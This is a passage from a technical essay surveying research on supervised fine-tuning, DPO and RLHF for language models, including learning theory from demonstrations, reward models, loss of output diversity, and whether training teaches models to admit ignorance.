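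Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the rule for correctness is simple, in that it belongs to a known, limited set R. They let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way.

A small example shows how different these assumptions are. If 10 questions have 3 correct answers each, a single rule can specify the correct answers to all 10. For each question, a demonstrator who chooses evenly among one or more correct answers could use one (3 ways), two (3 ways) or all three (1 way), which makes 7 ways. Across 10 questions, there are 7^10 = 282,475,249 such demonstrators, all of whom are always right. If demonstrators can also favour some answers over others, there are infinitely many.

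Each further question multiplies the number of demonstrators by 7, which adds about 1.95 to log|Π|, but the number of correctness rules stays at one. If the pool contains at least as many questions as the learner has examples, log|Π|/m is at least about 1.95. The guarantee for likelihood maximisation is then trivial, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

Any small set of always-correct demonstrators can be turned into a set of rules that is no larger, by writing one rule per demonstrator that counts exactly the answers she might give as correct. Assuming a simple rule is therefore weaker than assuming a simple demonstrator, at least when demonstrators make no mistakes. It also seems more natural for open-ended behaviour. What makes a reply gentle may be hard to define, but it is probably less complicated than the habits of everyone who might write one.

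### How likelihood picks the wrong policy

Joshi and colleagues construct cases in which the method fails, because an empty guarantee does not prove failure. In one case, every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. The learner considers a strict rule, under which only 0 is correct, and a lenient rule, under which both are correct. The strict rule is true, so the demonstrator always writes 0.

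All the examples fit both rules. A policy could answer 0 to every question in the training data and 1 to every other question. The lenient rule permits this policy, and it gives every target answer a probability of 1, so no policy has a higher likelihood. If the pool has 100 times as many questions as the training data, this policy is right at most 1% of the time.

However, the policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood. The construction relies on an unlucky choice between these two policies, but a neural network trained on a thousand zeros would almost certainly answer 0 to the next question. The result shows that likelihood alone does not determine how a model answers new questions. For a language model, that also depends on pretraining and the training algorithm.

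Their other construction has no tie and uses only one question. Ten answers are correct under rule A and 11 under rule B, but only one is correct under both. Rule B is the true rule, and the demonstrator always gives the shared answer. To keep the set of policies small, the learner considers only one policy per rule, which picks uniformly at random from the answers that rule allows.

Policy A gives the shared answer a probability of 1/10, and policy B gives it 1/11, so policy A always has the higher likelihood. After 100 examples, its likelihood is about 13,800 times policy B's, even though nine of its ten answers are wrong. More data widens this gap, because likelihood favours the policy that puts more probability on the answers shown, and a policy that allows fewer answers can give each one more probability.

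Ordinary SFT would have no trouble with this question either. It does not have to choose evenly among answers, so it would raise the probability of the shared answer towards 1 and answer correctly. The failure comes from assuming the wrong kind of demonstrator. Real models may have the same problem, but the construction doesn't show how often.

### A learner that weighs rules

The method that succeeds works with the correctness rules directly. For an always-correct demonstrator, it goes through the examples once.

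1. Give every rule in R a weight of 1.
2. For each new question, find the answer with the most support, meaning the largest total weight of rules that count it as correct, and give that answer.
3. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and set the weight of every rule that counts it as wrong to zero.
4. Double the weight of every remaining rule that counts the learner's own answer as wrong.

Suppose there are four rules and two possible answers, A and B.

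| Rule | Is A correct? | Is B correct? | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |

The learner answers A, which has a support of 3, against 2 for B. The demonstrator then answers B, which eliminates rules 1 and 2. The learner still does not know whether A was correct, since rule 3 allows both answers. But if rule 4 is correct, A was a mistake, so rule 4 gets more influence over the next answer.

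The doubling limits the number of mistakes. It adds an amount equal to the weight of the rules that accept only the demonstrator's answer, while step 3 removes at least the weight of the rules that accept only the learner's answer. Because the learner chose the answer with the most support, step 3 removes at least as much weight as the doubling adds, so the total never rises above its starting value, |R|. In the table, the learner removes 2 and adds 1.

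Meanwhile, the true rule's weight never drops to zero, and it doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which cannot exceed the total weight, so M is at most log₂|R|. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it answers. Without the doubling step, it could make hundreds of thousands.

To turn this into a policy for new questions, Joshi and colleagues save the learner as it was before each training example and pick one of these versions at random for each new question. Since the versions together made at most 19 mistakes on the training questions, 2,000 examples are enough for an average error rate below 1%. In general, the number of examples needed for an error rate of ε grows in proportion to log|R|/ε, a formula that does not include the number of correct answers.

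The learner handles both cases above without comparisons or scores. It answers 0 in the first and gives the shared answer in the second, because both rules accept those answers. The theorem is therefore an argument against a particular use of target answers, and it doesn't support the idea that they contain too little information.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, one conflict with her answer is not enough to dismiss a rule. Joshi and colleagues therefore give a version of the method that only reduces the rule's weight after a conflict. This version may need many more examples, in proportion to 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

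*The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, 2026) proves that no method can avoid this in general if the learner gives a single answer. Suppose one of two answers is correct and the demonstrator gives it 52% of the time. To come within 1 percentage point of her accuracy, the learner has to find out which answer she favours. Detecting such a small bias takes on the order of 10,000 examples.

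If a learner may give two answers and only the better one counts, it can give both and ignore the bias. Chakraborty and Ma show that with two or more answers, the required number of examples again grows in proportion to 1/ε, however poor the demonstrator is. This suggests that flawed target answers do less harm when a user can choose between two drafts. But the user then has to judge the drafts, which a single target answer was supposed to make unnecessary.

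### How far this applies to language models

The learner keeps a separate weight for every rule, which is impossible at the scale of a language model. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating R as every reward model a network could produce with different parameter values. If each parameter takes 32 bits, log₂|R| is at most 32 times the number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the guarantee would allow 32 billion mistakes, while InstructGPT's supervised training used only about 13,000 target answers. Joshi and colleagues call this count crude, and the real requirement could be far smaller, but they have not proved this.

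The theorem also assumes that R contains the true rule. This is plausible when judging whether a proof is valid or a program works, but nobody knows which set of rules for judging gentleness would be both small enough and certain to include the right one.

The analysis also leaves out pretraining. A pretrained model already captures some of the similarities between answers, which may be why SFT works as well as it does. Joshi and colleagues leave open how much this matters, and whether a practical version of their method would beat SFT on a real language model. Their result shows that maximising likelihood is not always the best way to use correct answers, but not that it works badly in practice.

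### Why a reward model should make no difference

Joshi and colleagues' learner replaces likelihood with a search over rules for judging answers. RLHF also learns a way of judging answers, the reward model, but fits it to comparisons. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that under ideal conditions, going through a reward model has no benefit.

Their proof concerns DPO, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving this for the score gives

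r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on x

When two answers to the same prompt are compared, the last term cancels. In the earlier example of the rejected essay, the scores were 1 for the reply that opens with "That" and −2 for the one that opens with "Obviously", and β was 1. The best policy raised the probability of "That" from 40% to 48.4% and cut that of "Obviously" from 5% to 0.3%. The logarithms of these two changes are 0.19 and −2.81, and they differ by 3, exactly as the scores do. The policy's probabilities therefore already contain the score differences, and DPO puts them straight into the usual loss for comparisons:

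−log σ( β log[π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69.

Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO give the same result, for any number of comparisons, if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same scores and training always finds the optimum. Under these conditions, the reward model that best fits the comparisons has the same scores as the DPO policy that best fits them, so reinforcement learning on those scores produces that same policy.

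Another, more general reason to doubt the value of a reward model is that it cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to train it. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's new answers, so this step adds no new human judgements.

Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for target answers. The SPIN method turns these into comparisons by treating each target answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. A simple variant of SPIN makes the same update as SFT on average, so creating comparisons this way adds nothing to the target answers.

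### The experiments disagree

In practice, using a separate reward model helps. Swamy and colleagues trained open Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries and comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They fine-tuned each model on target summaries, then trained it with DPO on the comparisons. Separately, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model. They had the policy write 25 summaries of each post and used the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest as pairs for DPO.

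Only the training pairs changed. Everything else, including the optimiser and the number of updates, stayed the same. The policy trained on the new pairs did clearly better, with GPT-4o as the judge. When the researchers varied the amount of comparison data, the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points. A round with the reward model even improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human judgements.

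Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations that they or other researchers had proposed.

| Possible explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The policy's own answers are more informative | Their scores come from a reward model fitted to the same comparisons |
| DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model | Both versions used the same form of penalty, and the gap remained |
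| More answers make the optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The reward model still helped when all the summaries came from one supervised model |
| Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers | They were already more accurate on familiar answers, which this does not explain |

None of this evidence is decisive. Swamy and colleagues accept that some of these factors may contribute, but conclude that even all of them together are probably not a full explanation.

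### A simple judge and a good writer

They favour the explanation that judging is simpler than writing. Judging a path through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy that finds such a path from any starting point has to choose a correct turn at every junction.

This would explain why the experimental results can differ from what the proof predicts. A reward model and a policy may be able to express the same scores, but neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, a reward model can learn it from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best according to some simple reward model, while DPO has to search all possible policies. Swamy and colleagues, like Joshi and colleagues,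 assume that the standard for good answers is simple.

They offer three pieces of evidence. First, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the policy's size, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries does not take much capacity.

They then tested two tasks in which judging should be no simpler than writing. The first was to summarise each post in two words, which leaves little to plan. The reward model's advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point at most. The second task scored each summary by its overlap with a particular reference summary. A perfect judge would have to know every reference summary, and a model that knew them could copy them out. The reward model gave no advantage on this task.

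The hypothesis predicts these results, but the overlap test has a weakness. The reward model is given only the post and the summary, so it has to predict or memorise the reference. It may have been inaccurate, and an inaccurate reward model would not help under any of the explanations.

Both methods compared in this work learned from people's preferences, and target answers served only to prepare the starting model. The experiments therefore support using a separate reward model once preference comparisons exist, but they do not show how well training on the same number of well-chosen target answers would have worked.

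### Judging well without being able to write

Swamy and colleagues also found that DPO policies are worse than separate reward models at predicting which summary people prefer. They take this as further support for their hypothesis, arguing that a DPO policy has to learn to write in order to judge. However, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a DPO policy can learn to judge without learning to write.

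In one experiment, the task was to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. A one-billion-parameter model was trained with the DPO loss to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. On new networks, it gave the valid route a higher probability than the invalid one 99.3% of the time, but it did not generate a single valid route. A separate reward model ranked the valid route higher slightly less often, 98.0% of the time.

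The DPO score measures how much an answer's probability has changed since training began. So if the probability of a valid route rises from one in a billion to one in ten million, while the probabilities of invalid routes stay the same, the model ranks valid routes above invalid ones perfectly but still almost never writes a valid route.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of DPO scores to their dependence on particular words. A separate reward model calculates its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. A DPO score is a sum over tokens, so raising one answer's score may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it.

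They tested this by training separate reward models and DPO models to prefer four replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Both ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the reward models were still right every time, but the DPO models were right only about 2% of the time because they had learned to prefer the original wordings. The difference was smaller with ordinary chat data, and on new subjects such as maths and code, DPO models often did as well or better.

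This matters for abstract behaviours, because "That must sting" and "I'm so sorry to hear it" should get similar scores for gentleness even though they share almost no words. A reward model that works from meaning is more likely to rate them similarly than a score based on token probabilities. This advantage of learned objectives doesn't depend on judging being simpler than writing.

The two explanations are compatible. The route puzzle is a task in which judging an answer is much easier than writing one, and Razin and colleagues do not dispute that such tasks exist. They remove one piece of evidence for Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, but the results on two-word summaries and small reward models still support it.

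### Do small mistakes compound?

Another explanation for the success of reinforcement learning is that it trains the model on its own text, which reduces exposure bias, where one mistake can lead to more.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) applies bounds from research on imitation to text. If a model's error rate per token is ε when it continues the demonstrator's text, its total error over an answer of T tokens lies between roughly εT and εT². The total is near εT if mistakes don't affect later tokens, and near εT² if each mistake ruins everything after it, since the losses summed over all positions then grow with the square of the length. For an error rate of 0.1% and an answer of 100 tokens, the bounds are 0.1 and 10 bad tokens.

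We can't conclude much from such a wide range, so it helps to measure where a model falls within it. *MiniLLM* (2023), which is about training small models to imitate large ones, measures this as the percentage by which the total error exceeds εT. In this example, a total of 0.15 would mean exposure bias had added 50% to the error.

There are reasons to expect text to be far from the worst case. The bound comes from problems like driving, where a learner can discover through practice how to steer back onto the road. Swamy and colleagues point out that a language model cannot take back a token it has written unless developers give it a way to backtrack, so it has less to learn about recovery from practice. This seems a little too strong, since a model can still write "actually, that's wrong" and continue from there, but that also means one bad token need not ruin the rest. Pretraining also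 includes a great deal of clumsy and mistaken text, so a language model's own mistakes probably resemble its training data more than the edge of the road resembled ALVINN's.

The summarisation experiments give mixed evidence about compounding errors. Such errors would also explain why the reward model barely helped with two-word summaries, which leave almost no room for errors to build up. They do not explain why it gave no advantage when summaries were scored by word overlap, since those summaries were of normal length. In that experiment, though, the reward model may just have been a poor judge.

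Exposure bias may well explain part of what reinforcement learning adds, especially in long answers and in agents that take many steps, but it cannot explain the failures that Joshi and colleagues construct. They treat each answer as a single choice, so there are no later tokens for an early mistake to affect, and likelihood maximisation can still produce the wrong policy.

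## Creative requests and the variety of answers

In Joshi and colleagues' theorem, any correct answer earned full credit, so a learner lost nothing by giving the same one every time. Such repetition may not bother someone who asks for a single metaphor about time, but it will bother someone who asks for ten and gets ten that compare time to a river. It may also bother a teacher whose students all get that metaphor. A common argument against SFT is that it causes this sameness by making every good answer less likely except the one in the data. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg doubted that variety was a strong reason to prefer reinforcement learning, and later measurements partly support him.

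### Repetition within and across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, filtered logs of real chatbot conversations and kept 26,070 queries with no single right answer. More than half are requests for creative content. For 100 of the queries, the researchers drew 50 answers from each of more than 70 models, with sampling settings that allow a lot of randomness.

To measure variety, the researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair. A value near 1 means that two answers mean nearly the same thing. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same query was above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: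 Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

Much of the measured similarity between answers to the same query comes from answering the same question, though some real repetition remains. Jiang and colleagues found that 61% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That looks extreme beside the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated queries, but *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that any two answers to the same query share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. The researchers therefore looked at pairs of answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity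 of these pairs was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8, depending on how the researchers told ideas apart.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. In a set of answers that Jiang and colleagues shared with them, 90% compared time to a river and 3% to a weaver. In new answers from 15 more recent models, 81% used a river. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried.

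Nobody knows how often people would compare time to a river, a standard image since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that language models had written most of the participants' answers. Without that figure, it's hard to tell whether a model has lost its variety or accurately reflects a human cliché.

### Answers that divide people

Preferring one metaphor over another is partly a matter of taste. To study this, Jiang and colleagues collected 18,750 ratings of single answers and 12,500 comparisons of two answers. Twenty-five people judged each item, whereas items in most datasets have only a few judgements each. The judges often disagreed, and on some pairs they split almost evenly.

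The researchers then compared the average human judgement with scores from six reward models, four language models acting as judges, and the probabilities that 56 language models gave each answer. All three kinds of score matched the human average less well on answers of similar quality and on answers that people disagreed about.

Part of this drop is a statistical effect. Among answers that people rated about equally, the average human ratings barely differ, and much of the remaining difference is noise, so even an excellent judge would show a lower correlation. The finding still matters for training because unequal scores for equally good answers can lead a policy to produce only one of them, as in the earlier example of the two gentle replies.

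### One example, many passes

Most of the models in these comparisons had probably gone through both SFT and training on preferences, and Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the repetition open. Following one example through training can suggest what SFT alone might contribute.

The rejected-essay example covered only one update. According to Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, one limitation of log loss is that further updates keep moving probability to the target until the alternatives have none left.

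Suppose a model completes "Time is a" with "river" 40% of the time, "thief" 30%, "train" 20% and "candle" 10%, and the only target answer uses "train". With full-size steps on the logits, repeated passes over this example have the following effect.

| Passes | River | Thief | Train | Candle | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 26% | 22% | 43% | 9% | 31% |
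| 3 | 11% | 10% | 74% | 5% | 57% |
| 10 | 3% | 3% | 92% | 2% | 85% |

The first pass hardly affects variety, because it mostly moves probability from common metaphors to a less common one. Later passes cause most of the loss. In a real dataset, other demonstrators' metaphors for similar prompts help preserve variety, but the more often a model sees the same examples, the easier it becomes to memorise each one separately.

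A single sample per prompt can narrow a model even if the samples are perfectly representative. Suppose half of all demonstrators would answer a prompt with "river" and half with "thief", but the dataset contains only one answer. A model that memorises it will always give that answer. Across all the datasets that chance could have produced, such models would on average use each word half the time, as people do. But any one model would repeat itself every time, while two people would give the same answer only half the time.

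*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) gives a general formula for how often two answers match. In this formula, differences between models trained on different samples always add to the expected repetition. But the habits a model has before fine-tuning can raise or lower the total, so a model fine-tuned on little data can also end up giving more varied answers than people do.

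They also prove that the model's chance of a match differs from the demonstrators' by at most the square root of the KL divergence, KL(demonstrators ‖ model). If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. Since SFT minimises this divergence, enough data from the right people should make a model's answers as varied as people's.

Their experiments support this. Before fine-tuning, three of four models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people answering the same survey questions. After enough training on people's survey answers, all four were close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out too repetitive and others too varied, and SFT moved both towards the human level. But surveys and collections of programs contain many people's answers to the same question, which a dataset with one answer per prompt lacks. The researchers did not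 test creative text.

### Measuring the loss of variety

Li and colleagues compared a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters and the same model after SFT. Each answered 100 questions 32 times, and the researchers used three measures of variety:

- N-gram diversity is the share of short word sequences in an answer that are distinct.
- Self-BLEU diversity is 100 minus a score for how much wording the answers share.
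- Sentence-BERT diversity is the average distance between embeddings of the answers.

The table also includes GEM, a training method that Li and colleagues propose as a repair.

| Measure (higher means more varied) | Pretrained | SFT | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram | 23.3 | 22.5 | 25.8 |
| Self-BLEU | 73.6 | 71.1 | 75.4 |
| Sentence-BERT | 14.2 | 13.9 | 15.4 |

Li and colleagues call the reduction significant, but it is only 2% to 3% on each measure. The comparison may understate the loss, since the pretrained model needed five worked examples in its prompt to answer questions at all, and these examples probably narrowed its answers. Still, the result only weakly supports the idea that SFT severely reduces variety.

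The effect is much clearer in stories. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on sets of about 200,000 short stories, each split equally among 5, 14 or 48 topics. The model wrote about fewer topics when its training stories covered fewer. In another experiment, models trained on more examples from a general instruction dataset wrote less varied stories.

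Skobelev and colleagues found that more data restored variety, which seems to contradict this result, but both findings follow from how log loss works. SFT moves a model towards the variety of its training data, so if the data are narrower than what the model already writes, more of them will narrow it further. Springer and colleagues also found that larger models write more varied stories than smaller ones after pretraining, but less varied stories after fine-tuning. They attribute this to larger models fitting narrow data more closely.

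### Does training on preferences narrow answers more?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, found that RLHF, which uses a learned objective, reduced variety further than SFT did. This suggests that SFT is not the main cause of repetition.

The researchers compared SFT and RLHF versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on summarising Reddit posts and following general instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge. RLHF gave better answers in both tasks, including on inputs unlike the training data. Both versions got worse by a similar amount when summarising news articles instead of Reddit posts, but the RLHF version declined much less on instructions with several steps. So RLHF's advantage in generalisation was clearest when the new inputs were very different from the training data.

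To measure variety, the researchers generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, though they contradicted each other about as often. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. On general instructions, early experiments showed no meaningful difference in variety, but the researchers suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers. The evidence that RLHF reduces variety more than SFT therefore comes from summaries, where a reader usually wants one good answer, and not from stories or poems.

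A learned score could have this effect through the KL-penalised objective. If 60 people in 100 prefer metaphor A to metaphor B, a reward model that fits these preferences perfectly scores A about 0.41 higher. With a penalty strength β of 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.41/0.05), or more than 3,000, so B almost never appears even though 40% of people prefer it.

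Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger penalty reduced both variety and quality, although by this reasoning it should preserve more variety. Real training evidently doesn't follow the formula closely, and they could not explain why.

### The stage at which variety disappears

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety after each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the intermediate versions. The Think version learned from step-by-step reasoning written by two other models. The Instruct version started from Think after its SFT stage and had a second round of SFT on answers from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the pretrained model's variety in meaning each version lost or regained, averaged over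 15 tasks.

| Version | After SFT | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | −7% | 93% |

The largest losses occur during SFT, which contradicts the view that preferences are to blame. But SFT also restored variety in the Instruct model, which started with 38% of the pretrained model's variety and had 62% after its second round of SFT. Retraining any narrowed model might have helped a little, so the wider range of sources may not explain the whole recovery. Still, the recovery is hard to reconcile with the idea that log loss always narrows a model.

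DPO then removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, perhaps because Think had little left. So the stage at which a model loses variety seems to depend on the data as well as the method. RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence about RLHF, because RL-Zero's training focused on areas such as mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer.

In creative writing, less variety may come with better stories. Across 16 stories per prompt, the pretrained model produced the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct stories, and the final Think and Instruct models about 2.6. But a model judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all the variety, and the judge preferred its stories in only about half of its comparisons.

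Whether training made these same stories more varied depends on the measure. Between the pretrained model and the final Think model, a score for varied wording, based on distinct phrases, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping because it consisted of wrong answers. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the narrowing of correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following precise instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. This separation can't be made as cleanly for stories, because they have no checkable answers.

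### A taste for the familiar

Annotators' taste may add to the narrowing. Skobelev and colleagues describe research by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that people tend to prefer answers that a pretrained model gives a higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct (typicality bias). A reward model that fits people's preferences perfectly will reproduce this bias, so collecting more comparisons does not help.

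Even a mild bias toward familiarity can have a large effect. Suppose people like the four metaphors in the earlier example equally, except for a small familiarity bonus of 0.1 times the logarithm of the reference model's probability. With β at 0.05, the best policy's probabilities are proportional to the cubes of the original ones. "River" rises from 40% to 64%, while "train" falls from 20% to 8% and "candle" from 10% to 1%.

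Model judges also tend to prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it, according to earlier work summarised in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026). More reassuringly, the paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable text when it acts as a judge.

Written answers can also be a source of clichés. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. It also cites a study by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it, unlike in the Think version of Olmo 3. This disagreement is another reason to doubt that any one stage is always responsible for reducing variety.

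### Repairs within SFT

Several researchers have tried to preserve more variety while still training on target answers. GEM does this by changing the loss. In a simplified version, each step raises the target token's logit and lowers the logit of only the most likely wrong token by the same amount. Training stops once the target is the most likely token. In the metaphor example, this takes two steps and ends with "train" at 41%, "river" at 27%, "thief" at 22% and "candle" at 10%. The chance that two answers match stays at about 30%.

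The working version is more gradual. Ordinary SFT pushes an alternative down in proportion to its probability p, while GEM uses p^(1/β), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. Here β is a setting of the method, usually 0.7, and is unrelated to the KL penalty. When the target has 90% of the probability and one alternative has the other 10%, the push on the alternative is 0.04 instead of 0.10. This protects unlikely tokens, good or bad. If a tenth of demonstrators write curt replies, the ideal GEM model is curt about 18% of the time, because it spreads probability more evenly than the demonstrators do. That may suit a brainstorming tool, but it's a drawback when the goal is to train a model to be gentle.

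Li and colleagues found that the extra variety helped when something could choose among the answers. They generated 32 answers to each of 805 chat questions and let a reward model pick the best. The answers picked from GEM beat GPT-4's 50.4% of the time, compared with 47.3% for ordinary SFT. With only one answer per question, the two methods were almost equal. On a programming test, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts was correct rose from 75.5% to 82.5%. GEM also did slightly better at school mathematics, but Li and colleagues did not test creative writing separately.

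*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) encourages variety only where there seems to be a real choice. For example, the first word of an explanation could vary, but the next digit in a calculation should usually be certain. The method selects positions where the model's two most likely tokens have a relatively low combined probability. In the best setting, these make up about 30% of all positions. At these positions, it adds (p − 1/2)² to the loss, where p is the probability of the target token. At p = 0.9, this cuts the pull towards the target to about 28% of its usual strength. Training still pushes p towards 1, where the combined loss is lowest.

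The tests of SED-SFT covered only mathematics. Its answers shared less wording, with a Self-BLEU score of 35.57, compared with 43.12 for ordinary SFT and 38.53 for GEM. Right after SFT, its accuracy was slightly lower than that of ordinary SFT, by 1.04 points for a Qwen model and 0.21 for a Llama model. After a further round of reinforcement learning, it was higher by 1.20 and 2.06 points. GEM did worse than ordinary SFT in these tests, both before and after reinforcement learning, so its extra variety does not help everywhere.

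*Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026) introduces DRY-SFT, which keeps the ordinary log loss but changes the target answers. The model solves a problem, then looks at its earlier solutions and writes a different one, repeating this until it has five. It is then trained on each solution paired with the original problem alone, so it learns to produce on its first attempt the solutions it previously wrote only after seeing the others.

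The researchers tested this on three sets of programming problems. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts was correct rose by 10.8, 12.5 and 12.4 percentage points, but the chance that a single attempt was correct fell by about 2 points on two of the sets and 6 on the third. The correct programs also differed more in structure, not just in details such as variable names. Fine-tuning on five solutions that the model had written independently had little effect, which suggests that extra solutions help only if they differ from each other.

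This is the most direct evidence that SFT can teach variety when each prompt has several different answers, but it comes only from code, where tests can pick out the program that works. Fithian and colleagues did not filter out wrong solutions before training. A similar method for metaphors might produce five fresh images, or one good image and four strained ones, and a user who asks for a single metaphor could get any of them.

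For creative requests, an easier option is to change the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among answers with a clear central idea, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several different stories at once also increased variety, but not to the level of the pretrained model.

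Springer and colleagues did better by changing the training. During pretraining, their model learned to write short labels for a passage's topic, place and characters before the passage. In SFT, it learned to write a story from such labels, but the loss ignored the labels, so training did not directly narrow the choice of subject. The 2.5-billion-parameter model recovered about 85% of the variety in stories that ordinary SFT had removed. However, developers have to add the labels before pretraining. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers used the same fine-tuning on an ordinary pretrained model.

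## Admitting ignorance

People want an assistant to answer a question if it knows the answer and to say "I don't know" if it doesn't. The right output therefore depends on what the model knows as well as on the prompt, whereas a good metaphor about time is good whoever writes it. If the model doesn't know the answer, training it on a factually correct one can teach it to guess instead of admitting ignorance.

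### Goldberg's reasons for reinforcement learning

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, asks why anyone would use reinforcement learning when imitating written answers is so much simpler. He sorts requests into three kinds:

- Text-grounded requests supply a text and ask for something based only on it, such as a summary or a translation.
- Knowledge-seeking requests ask for a true answer from what the model learned in training, such as the common causes of flu.
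- Creative requests ask for something new, such as a story.

He finds the argument from variety intuitive, and adds that SFT may train the model on a phrasing that is hard to learn when it already has a good one. But he is not convinced that this matters much, because SFT works well in practice and reinforcement learning is hard. The model gets a score only at the end of an answer, so it's unclear which parts affected the score, and human scoring is slow and expensive.

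He gives more weight to negative feedback. Demonstrations only show what is right, so a careless or hostile demonstrator can mislead a learner by leaving out the examples that would expose a wrong rule. A learner that tries its own answers and is told which are wrong can't be misled in this way, provided the feedback is truthful. For example, if every demonstration answers a question whose answer the model knows, the rules "always answer" and "answer only what you know" fit the data equally well. Negative feedback on a few failed guesses at unknown questions would rule out "always answer".

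Joshi and colleagues' theorem weakens this argument, since their learner sees only correct answers and still makes few mistakes. But the theorem assumes that the demonstrator's answers are right for the learner to give, which isn't true when an answer depends on a fact the learner doesn't know.

### One target, two models

Goldberg's main argument comes from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to The Decoder, Schulman described a pretrained model as holding a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns this graph into answers. If the model is trained to name the genre of Star Wars and its graph contains "sci-fi", it learns to output what it knows. If it is trained to name the spin-off film about Han Solo but has never come across *Solo*, it learns to answer without knowing. Leo Gao made a similar point in 2021 in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*,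 warning that a demonstrator may know more than the model that imitates her.

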